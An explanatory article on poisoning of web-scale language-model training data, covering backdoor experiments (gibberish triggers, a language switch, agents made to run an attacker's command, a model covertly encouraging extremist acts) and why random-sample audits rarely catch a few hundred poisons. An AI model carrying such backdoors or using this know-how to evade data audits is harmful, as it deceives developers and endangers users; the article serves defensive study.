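# Why random samples miss rare poisoned documents in web-scale training data

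## Training corpora, poisoned documents and audits by sample

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from public web text, and anyone who can publish a web page can try to get poisoned text into the training data. The simplest way to check such a collection is to read a random sample of its documents. This works well for defects that affect one document in ten or one in fifty, but it is much less useful for finding poisoned documents, which may number a few hundred among billions.

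### How developers build a corpus

A corpus is the whole collection of documents on which developers train a model. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token in the corpus. Tokens are roughly chunks of words. A common word may be a single token, and a rare one may be several. Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly crawls and archives billions of web pages (*From Tokens To Agents*, a 2026 guide for researchers).

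FineWeb, a well-known open corpus, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, counted about 24 billion English documents in a later version.

For a view of the whole process, Dolma 3 is more useful, because the Allen Institute for AI published the steps by which it built this corpus for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives these counts for the web pages, which make up about three quarters of the final tokens:

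| Step | What the developers did | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | Took 104 Common Crawl dumps, up to the end of 2024, and reduced the pages to plain text | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filtering | Dropped blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Removed identical copies | 12.8 billion |
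| Fuzzy deduplication | Removed near-identical copies, keeping the most recent | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as headers and footers | 9.7 billion |
| Selection and mixing | Sorted pages by topic and quality, then drew the training mix | 3.15 billion |

Academic PDFs, program code, mathematics pages and encyclopedias bring the final mix to 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 1,500 tokens per document. The developers also deliberately repeat some high-quality text, so a high-scoring page may appear more than once during training.

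The token figure depends on how the text is processed. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports 6.35 trillion tokens for the same mix, but its researchers used a different tokenizer and kept some repeated passages that Olmo's developers had marked for removal. Document counts do not depend on the tokenizer, which is one reason to prefer them when reasoning about samples.

The steps in the table remove junk, copies and foreign-language text, but none is designed to detect poison that reads like an ordinary page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planted comments on crawled web pages and ran the pages through filters of the kind used for Dolma 3. Of the pages whose planted comment survived text extraction, 5.5% passed every filter. When the natural comments were left in place, 7.2% passed, a difference the researchers did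 not consider significant. The filters removed most pages with comments, at about the same rate whether the comments were planted or natural.

### Poisons, backdoors and triggers

A poison, or poisoned document, is a training document that someone planted or altered to change what the model learns. Some poisons are meant to bias the model's output in general. Others install a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or a circumstance.

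In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless example by continuing to train a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. The resulting model wrote English as before, but switched to German once the trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers measured how often the trigger worked, how often the model stayed in English without it, and how often the model ignored a similar-looking phrase. Successful attacks scored close to the maximum on the first measure and did not lower the other two. Someone who tests such a model without knowing the trigger will therefore see nothing unusual, which is a good reason to check the training data as well.

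What an inspector would see in a poisoned document depends on the attack. The idea of a clean-label poison comes from image classifiers, which train on labelled pictures. A crude attacker labels a picture of a frog "aeroplane", and anyone who compares the picture with its label can catch the mismatch. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports a test in which human experts filtered out 91.67% of poisons that were wrong only in their labels.

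Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) removed that giveaway in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attacker doesn't control the labels and alters the pictures instead. The attack aims to change the classifier's answer on one chosen test image while leaving overall performance intact. When the researchers trained the whole network, about 50 altered pictures made the attack reliable. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes a version in which the poisoned pictures have correct labels and look unmodified to a human observer.

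A correctly labeled picture can still look suspicious, though. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) notes that people may give a picture the same label even when it is full of visible noise. According to *HalluProbe* (2026), clean-label backdoors are generally weaker than those that rely on false labels, but filters that search for inconsistent labels are less effective against them.

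The term doesn't apply directly to web documents, because they have no labels. The closest equivalent is a document that looks correct, in that it is grammatical, stays on its subject and contains no error a reader could point to. Graf and colleagues wrote short passages much like this, each favouring one of two competing companies (Citroën and Renault were one pair) on grounds such as reliability or comfort. They mixed the passages into the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the models shifted towards the favoured company. A fact-checker who read one of the car passages would find an opinion about cars. The passage is poison because of why someone planted it and how many others like it there are, and a single document may not reveal either.

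### Count and rate

The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned documents in a corpus. The poison rate is k/N, where N is the total number of documents. If the count stays fixed, the rate falls as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor at every model size they tried. Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest, a more than twentyfold drop.

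In Dolma 3's final mix, 250 poisons would be about one document in 15 million, or 0.0000065% of documents. They would make up 0.0000071% of tokens, which is almost the same rate only because those poisons happened to be about as long as an average Dolma 3 document. Graf and colleagues' simulated comments averaged 37.5 words. If 250 pages each carried one such comment, the rate in documents would not change, but planted tokens would make up a share of the text about thirty times smaller. Document and token rates also differ for legitimate sources. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.067% of the documents in the pool from which the developers drew the Dolma 3 mix, but only 0.04% of its tokens.

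Published rates therefore need converting to the same unit before anyone compares them. The lowest rate at which Graf and colleagues trained models was 0.001% of tokens. Across all of Dolma 3, that would mean 59 million poisoned tokens, or about 35,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. When an auditor samples whole documents, the share of documents that are poisoned determines how often one turns up. The share of a poisoned document that the attacker wrote affects whether a reviewer then notices the poison.

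### What audits by random sample have found

In a sample audit, someone inspects n documents drawn at random and judges the whole corpus from them. The best-known example in this field, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), sampled lines of text instead of documents. Fifty-one volunteers checked 205 single-language or language-pair collections from five large web datasets. For each collection, they marked 100 random lines, or fewer if the collection was smaller, as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language, or not language at all.

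The volunteers read about 21,000 sentences out of more than 18 billion. That was enough to establish that 87 of the 205 collections had less than 50% usable text, and the samples from 15 of them did not contain one correct sentence. An English speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, though an unfamiliar language could take two hours of investigation. The researchers call their percentages rough estimates. They recommend that everyone look at a sample before using or releasing a dataset, which is good advice for the defects they had in mind.

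Their result also depended on sampling each language separately and concentrating on the smallest. A random line from all of mC4, one of the five datasets, is more than 63% likely to come from one of its eight largest languages, all of which had near-perfect text. The audited part of mC4 was 93% correct when languages were weighted by size and 72% correct when they were counted equally. A single random sample of the full dataset would have measured average sentence quality accurately but provided very little information about Shona or Hawaiian.

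Later audits sampled whole documents in the same way. The team behind HPLT, a European collection of web text in many languages, drew 50 random documents from each of four groups of crawls in 22 languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that for most languages, pornography and wrong-language text each made up around 0–3% of documents, while about 10% of documents looked unnatural. For the next release, Oepen and colleagues had speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 documents each, 348 on average, and published 95% confidence intervals. Between 66% and 75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian, and between 29% and 43% of the English documents had leftovers such as menu items or truncated text.

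These intervals are informative about common problems but give almost no information about rare ones. For documents in the English part of HPLT 3.0 that are in another language, the interval is 0–1%. That part has 18 billion documents, so the sample is compatible with any number of wrong-language documents from zero to 180 million. This is precise enough to decide whether the language filter works. Readers also disagreed with each other. Of two people who checked Czech, one marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and the other marked 1%.

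*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) provides a case where the true frequencies are known. It examines the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, which has 26.5 million documents. A machine-generated content farm accounted for 1.4 million of them (5.32%) and had passed all the corpus's filters. A random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 of its pages, and a language model that read one such sample identified the farm. The corpus also contained a much smaller farm of 1,717 adult pages, which a random sample of 300 would include about once in fifty attempts. The researchers found it by sampling only pages whose language the software had identified with low confidence. Even this smaller farm was a thousand times more frequent in its corpus than 250 poisoned documents would be in Dolma 3.

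### Three questions for an audit

Finding nothing in a random sample can seem to answer any of three questions, but it is a good answer to only one.

- **How common is a defect?** This is what the published audits ask. A few hundred documents give a usable estimate with an interval around it, and for a common defect the interval is narrow enough to act on.

- **Is there any poison at all?** One confirmed poison settles the matter as a yes. A sample without any cannot settle it as a no. Epidemiologists know the problem from disease surveys, and *Surveillance of Wild Birds for Avian Influenza Virus* treats the presence of a virus and its prevalence as separate matters. A negative survey shows only that prevalence was below some detectable level at that time and place, and the article asks researchers to report that level. In a corpus the level may be no comfort. An audit that could rule out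 any poison rate above 0.01% would still leave room for 387,000 poisons in Dolma 3's final mix.

- **Have all the poisons been removed?** A developer asks this after cleaning a corpus. Here *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, which covers ways to show that a population is free of an infection, sets out the standard for certainty: test every individual, with a test that makes no errors. It adds that neither condition is achievable in practice. Corpora bring a further difficulty, since any poisons still present after cleaning are the ones that the cleaning method failed to recognise, and running the same method again is weak evidence that they are gone.

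### The argument in steps

The case against relying on random samples to rule out poisoning runs as follows.

1. An attack needs only a small count of poisons. The evidence comes from simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in those experiments, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

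2. Corpora are huge, so a small count means a tiny rate.

3. A random sample of affordable size will probably contain no poison. With 250 poisons in Dolma 3's final mix, a draw of 1,000 documents would include one about once in 15,000 attempts.

4. If the sample does contain a poison, the reader may not recognise it, because its content can look correct.

5. A clean sample therefore says little about whether the corpus is poisoned.

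## How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Until 2025, research on poisoning during pretraining mostly assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data rather than a fixed number of documents. If an attack needs 0.1% of all documents, an auditor's random sample of 3,000 will contain about three poisoned documents, whatever the size of the corpus. But if the attack needs only a fixed 250 documents, they become harder to find as the developer adds clean ones.

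### From a percentage to a count

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) is the usual example of the percentage approach. It showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data can plant backdoors for several purposes. But as Souly and colleagues point out, Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. At a fixed percentage, each model received the same amount of poison, so the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the amount mattered.

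In a large corpus, 0.1% is a lot of text. Souly and colleagues trained models on up to 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. For Dolma 3's final mix, 0.1% is about 3.5 million such documents. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, poisoning would become less practical as models grew.

Research on images had already given evidence that an attack needs a certain number of poisons rather than a certain share of the training set. Carlini and Terzis (*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, 2021) attacked models that learn from captioned web images to match pictures with descriptions. Their backdoor made a model misclassify any picture that carried a small patch. They kept the number of poisons at 300 and increased the training set from 50,000 to 3 million examples, so the poison rate fell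 from 0.6% to 0.01%. The attack worked equally well at every size. With 75 poisons, it kept working up to a million examples but weakened at two and three million.

Carlini and Terzis suspect that once a model has been trained on the pattern enough times, more clean data makes no difference. If so, a count of poisoned documents near that threshold is more vulnerable to dilution than one well above it. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying any tested count to a much larger corpus.

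In tests of different model sizes, a model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

Another of their attacks, which aimed to change the model's answer on a single chosen picture, is weaker evidence that the number of poisons needed stays the same as the dataset grows. Three poisons among 3 million examples succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 poisons in a different dataset of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison, but five times as many poisons succeeded half as often there. Either the extra clean data or some other difference between the datasets must be responsible.

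### The 72-model experiment

To test directly how many poisoned documents an attack needs, Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran every version three times, for 72 models in all.

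The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study, since a model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to refuse them.

To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the results' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Text was already visibly damaged at a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended with a rise of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

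Anthropic's charts show that with 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly, ending at a rise of about 240, while the other three ended at roughly 400 to 500. With 500 poisoned documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. Doubling the count therefore made the result more uniform across sizes but didn't make the larger models' output more garbled.

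The charts also show when the backdoor appeared. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter model began to do so after about 150 to 250, whether it trained on half, the normal amount or double the normal amount of data. These 600-million-parameter runs isolate the effect of clean data, because its amount varied by a factor of four while the model stayed the same.

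Of the three counts tested, 250 was the smallest that worked, so the true minimum for this backdoor is probably between 100 and 250. That count also applies to documents averaging 1,680 tokens. Anthropic notes that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the training data could make the page longer. The experiment did not compare a few long poisoned documents with many short ones, so it does not show whether fewer, longer documents would also work.

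The same pattern held for a different behaviour, the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. Souly and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% with the total amount of data fixed, and success depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen. They also started the poisoning at three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. (A batch is the group of examples the model uses for one update.) The same amount of poison worked at each point, although the last model had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

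Besides the number of poisons, their distribution across batches also mattered. Poisons were less effective when many of them shared a batch. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, so packing many poisons into one update wastes some of their effect. In a real corpus, a few hundred poisons would almost never share a batch.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

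Fine-tuning is a shorter stage after pretraining, in which developers train the model on selected examples to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also poisoned this stage, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

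They repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, where they also tried the switch from English to German. For the language switch, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The poisoned share of the data fell from 5–9% in the smallest set to 0.05–0.09% in the largest.

The researchers then searched for a formula to describe these results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they arrived at

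success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the number of training examples and k the number of poisons. Each extra poison shrinks the exponent 0.9^k by a tenth, which moves the success rate towards 1. Solving for k shows that the count needed for a given success rate grows roughly as log log n, the logarithm of a logarithm, which is extremely slow growth. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the count needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. For the pretraining experiments on Pythia, the best formula did not contain n at all. The researchers warn that many formulas fit equally well over the range they tested, so this one is a poor guide to corpora of billions of documents.

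Other settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights. With 1,000 examples, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker doesn't choose the learning rate and usually won't know it, so no single number of poisoned examples is always enough, even for a simple backdoor.

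### Why a count might be enough

The likely explanation is that clean documents rarely contradict what the poisoned ones teach. Training adjusts a model's weights to make the text it has just read more probable, so each poisoned document makes the model more likely to produce gibberish after the trigger. An ordinary document that does not contain the trigger gives the model no example of what should normally follow it, so adding a billion such documents adds almost no evidence against the backdoor. By contrast, a poisoned document that promotes an opinion about a real company competes with everything else the corpus contains about that company.

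Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution from their larger training sets. This may well contribute, but it can't explain the results from runs that kept the model size fixed and changed only the amount of data.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor in much simpler models. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. Each input, including the poison, is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker adds a multiple of the poison to an input.

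Training balances two aims, few errors and small weights. As long as the classifier gets the poison "wrong", the poison pulls the weights in its own direction, and a longer poison pulls harder. A clean example can pull the other way only if it points partly along the same direction. Suppose there are n clean examples, each of length at most R, and let τ (tau) be a limit on how closely any of them lines up with the poison, where 0 means not at all. Let C be the importance of avoiding errors relative to keeping the weights small. The poison is certain to win if its length r satisfies

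r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

The term nτR limits how strongly the clean data can counteract the poison. It grows with n, so the poison length that guarantees success generally grows with the dataset. But if no clean example has any component along the poison's direction, then τ is 0 and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. This condition doesn't depend on n, so a poison that meets it works against any amount of clean data. Peinemann and colleagues prove that in this case the best poisoned classifier also gives the same answers as the best clean one on all clean inputs. An unused direction is the closest thing in this model to a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text.

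They extend the result to ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. This extension also assumes that the layers are very wide, that training moves the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values, and that the network's output does not change too abruptly near the poisoned example. In both cases the attacker knows some general facts, such as the number of training examples and the maximum length of an input, but none of the examples themselves. The researchers also tried the attack on seven real datasets, with at most about 50,000 training examples each. In the classification tests, one poisoned example made the model give the attacker's answer for every patched test input.

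These theorems make the explanation more credible, but they don't establish how many poisoned documents an attack on a language model needs. In the proofs, the attacker can make the poisoned data point as long a vector as necessary, whereas a web document is a sequence of ordinary tokens with no equivalent quantity to increase. Peinemann and colleagues also leave aside whether anyone would notice the poison, and a vector far longer than all the others would be easy to notice.

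### How backdoors fade

A backdoor fades with further training on clean data, even if that data never contradicts it. Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack's success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisons into the earlier data, but they compared only three mixtures and declined to draw a rule from them. When they fine-tuned Llama with all the poisons at the start, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Presumably the model also uses the weights that store the backdoor for other tasks, so learning from clean text gradually alters them.

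The backdoor's fading during pretraining gives limited protection, because developers normally shuffle the corpus and some poisoned documents will arrive near the end. The later training stages matter more. In one test, the researchers trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia the same kind of training cut it to almost zero.

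That test favours the defender, since the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. When Zhang and colleagues tried more ordinary safety training, gibberish backdoors survived it, but backdoors for complying with harmful requests mostly did not. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that lasts through realistic later training. Their figure of 250 documents is for planting a backdoor during pretraining, and the number needed for a backdoor in a finished product may be higher.

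### More complicated behaviours

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a fixed phrase is about as simple as backdoors get. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) compared a simple backdoor with a much more complicated one, using the same method to fine-tune the same open model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-Instruct.

The simple backdoor made the model answer one fixed sentence with another. It rarely worked with 640 training samples, nearly always worked with 832, and reached 100% by 896. The complicated backdoor was meant to make the model encourage users towards extreme acts in favour of a particular politician, but only if they already showed extreme views, and behave normally with everyone else. After training on about 60,000 conversations, the model encouraged such acts in 69.5% of the test conversations where it was supposed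 to. Versions with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters both reached 70%.

This is a ratio of nearly 70 to 1, although many of the 60,000 conversations are there to keep the behaviour hidden. They teach the model when not to show it, for example when the user supports a different politician. When Lamerton and Roger left these out, the behaviour appeared slightly more often where it was intended (77%), but it also appeared in 22% of conversations with users who had no extreme intent and 19% of those about the wrong politician.

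Similarly, at around 1,000 samples, the model with the simple backdoor gave the planted answer to 21% of inputs that did not contain the trigger. This rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 samples, so a backdoor may need many more poisoned samples to stay hidden than to work. But Souly and colleagues' models with the gibberish backdoor wrote normally without the trigger.

In the same study, the number of poisoned samples still seemed to matter more than the poison rate. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models, showing each one poisoned samples about 48,000 times and adding enough ordinary conversations to bring the poison rate to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. The behaviour appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of test conversations, respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. But the rates differ only by a factor of four, and all are very high for a pretraining corpus. At 3.125%, a random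 sample of 100 conversations would contain about three poisoned ones, and a language model that rated such a sample did pick one out.

Tens of thousands of poisoned documents is still a small number in a corpus of billions, but planting that many takes an attacker much more work than planting 250, and it leaves much more for an investigator to find.

### Backdoors that last into a finished agent

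Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from the pretraining corpus to a working agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, then put each through three further stages of clean training: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

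The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the tokens and tried two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that can turn up by itself in a user's request. The other was a rare string that someone would have to place where the agent will read it. They gave the agent 32 tries at each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any try produced the command. The finished agents had these success rates:

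| Model size | Trigger in ordinary text | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training did not remove the stronger backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 92.0% after the first of the three stages, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. This rate counts an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works. A single try will succeed less often, but a widely used agent gives an attacker many tries. On matching tasks without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs.

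All three models trained on the same amounts of clean text and poison, so the larger ones learned more from the same number of poisoned documents. This agrees with what Carlini and Terzis found for images. The poisons' content mattered even more than model size. With a different poison design at the same poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time on the 4-billion-parameter model, instead of 92.7%.

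A rate of 0.1% is a lot of poison, however: about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. To find out what happens with less, Hu and colleagues lowered the rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger:

| Poison rate (share of tokens) | Poisoned documents | Success rate, any of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

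Each row comes from a single training run, and results vary a good deal between runs. Three runs at 0.1% averaged 10.5%, about half the figure in the first row. The researchers also attribute the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to this variation. Still, the agent with 2,500 poisons never ran the command on these tasks without the trigger, so the weak effect seems to come from the poisons.

This is the best evidence against treating 250 as a general figure, but it does not show that an attack on agents requires a fixed percentage of poisoned documents. The corpus stayed the same size throughout, so the number and percentage of poisoned documents fell together. Separating the two would require keeping the number fixed while enlarging the corpus, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish attacks. Hu and colleagues also did not test the more effective trigger at lower rates, and it might work with far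 fewer than 500,000 documents.

### Damage to overall quality

Some effects of poisoning do depend on the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, set backdoors aside and asked how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as the poison rate rises. In their training runs, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

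Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate and C a constant (unrelated to the C in the linear classifier). The exponent a changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

A simple argument suggests that a should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the model's best weights by a distance proportional to ε. The error on clean text is lowest at the unpoisoned weights, and near a smooth minimum it rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, so the argument must fail somewhere for real models. They propose that the cause is a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases carry much of the signal and the smooth approximation fails.

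For an auditor, the size of the effect at low rates matters more than the exact exponent. Cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of a thousand cuts the damage by a factor of a thousand if the exponent is 1, or a million if it is 2. Halder and colleagues used higher rates than backdoor research does and caution that the law may not hold at very low ones, but the backdoor experiments also suggest that low rates do little damage. Souly and colleagues found no significant difference between a poisoned Pythia and a clean one on standard tests. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on such tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model. A developer is therefore unlikely to detect a few hundred poisoned documents from a drop in the model's general performance.

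### From counts to rates

Converting these counts into rates for larger corpora makes sense only if the count stays fixed as the corpus grows. If Hu and colleagues' most effective attack instead needed 0.1% of tokens in a corpus of any size, it would take about 30 million documents of 200 tokens in Dolma 3's final mix, or 0.8% of its documents. A random sample of 300 documents would then contain about two of them, so the case against random samples would not apply. The evidence for a fixed count is fairly strong for simple backdoors, but nobody has yet run the comparison that would settle the question for complicated behaviours planted in pretraining.

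If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the conclusion holds even if the estimate of that number is far off. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, even 60,000 poisoned ones would be only about one in 170,000. The table below gives the rates for three counts from the experiments. "Extrapolated" means that the experiment did not involve pretraining on a corpus that large, so the count might not be enough there. Souly and colleagues' largest run used 260 billion tokens, which is about 170 million documents at Dolma 3's average length. Hu and colleagues' runs used 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, which is also on the order of 100 million documents because FineWeb's documents are shorter. Lamerton and Roger's count comes from fine-tuning, so its whole row is extrapolated.

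| Poisons | Where the count comes from | 100 million documents | 1 billion documents | 10 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish backdoor, reliable at every model size tested (Souly and colleagues) | 0.00025% (1 in 400,000) | 0.000025% (1 in 4 million), extrapolated | 0.0000025% (1 in 40 million), extrapolated |
| 2,500 | Agent backdoor, 1.4% success in one run (Hu and colleagues) | 0.0025% (1 in 40,000) | 0.00025% (1 in 400,000), extrapolated | 0.000025% (1 in 4 million), extrapolated |
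| 60,000 | Complicated behaviour, about 70% success in fine-tuning (Lamerton and Roger) | 0.06% (1 in 1,700), extrapolated | 0.006% (1 in 17,000), extrapolated | 0.0006% (1 in 170,000), extrapolated |

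## The chance that a random sample contains a poison

An auditor can find a poison in a random sample only if the sample contains one. To isolate the effect of sampling, the probabilities below assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned document and never flags a clean one. Real auditors make mistakes, so these probabilities are the best that an actual audit could achieve.

### The formula

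Suppose a corpus has N documents, k of them poisoned, and an auditor draws n different documents so that every possible set of n is equally likely. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − k, n) of them consist entirely of clean documents. The detection probability is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

*Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies the same mathematics to a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. If an inspector tests ten with a perfect test, the first infected animal is missed with probability 90/100, the second is then missed with probability 89/99, and the third with probability 88/98. Multiplying these gives a 0.73 chance of missing all three, so testing a tenth of the shipment finds the infection only 27% of the time.

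For a large corpus there is a simpler approximation. If the sample is a small part of the corpus, each draw misses the poisons with probability close to 1 − k/N, and all n draws miss them with probability close to (1 − k/N)ⁿ. When k/N is small, 1 − k/N is almost equal to exp(−k/N), which gives

P ≈ 1 − exp(−nk/N).

A sample contains nk/N poisons on average. When this average is far below 1, it nearly equals the detection probability.

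### Sample size depends on the rate

In the approximation, the corpus size N and the number of poisons k appear only as the ratio k/N, the poison rate. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has the same 9.5% chance of containing a poison whether the corpus has 10 million documents or 10 billion. A bigger corpus is harder to audit only because a fixed number of poisons makes up a smaller share of it.

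To find the sample size for a 95% chance of detection, set exp(−n × rate) equal to 0.05. Then n × rate is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, so

n ≈ 3/rate.

A random sample needs about 0.7/rate documents to have an even chance of containing a poisoned one, and 4.6/rate to have a 99% chance. The table applies the formula to a range of rates, including some that the poisoning experiments suggest. The last column assumes one minute per document and a working year of 2,000 hours.

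| Poison rate | Chance that 1,000 documents include a poison | Documents needed for a 95% chance | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 170,000 (60,000 in 10 billion) | 0.6% | 500,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 4 million (250 in a billion) | 0.025% | 12 million | 100 years |
| 1 in 15 million (250 in Dolma 3's final mix) | 0.0065% | 46 million | 385 years |

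A minute per document is optimistic, because the average document in Dolma 3 has over 1,000 words and few people read that fast with any care. At a minute each, a team of 100 could finish the 12 million documents in a year, but nobody audits a corpus by hand on that scale. A machine could read 12 million documents quickly, but a developer who can afford that can probably afford to scan the whole corpus. The machine's mistakes would then matter more than the chance of a random sample missing the poison.

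The formula implies that an auditor must inspect about 3/k of the corpus, whatever its size, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of k poisons. With 250 poisons, that share is 1.2%.

Random samples are much more practical for fine-tuning data. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisons among 100,000 examples were enough to create a backdoor. A random sample of about 6,000 examples would have a 95% chance of containing at least one of 50 poisons, and one person could read it in 100 hours. Reading all 100,000 would take that person less than a year.

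### What a clean sample shows

If a sample of n documents contains no poison, the same formula gives a 95% upper limit of 3/n on the poison rate. A rate of 3/n would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time, and a higher rate even less often. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works for samples of more than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, who may otherwise take a record of no complications as proof that an operation is safe.

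If a random sample of 1,000 documents contains no poison, the upper limit on the poisoned share is 0.3%, which would be 11.6 million documents in Dolma 3's final mix. The limit rules out massive contamination, but an attack using 250 poisoned documents, or even 60,000, would be far below it.

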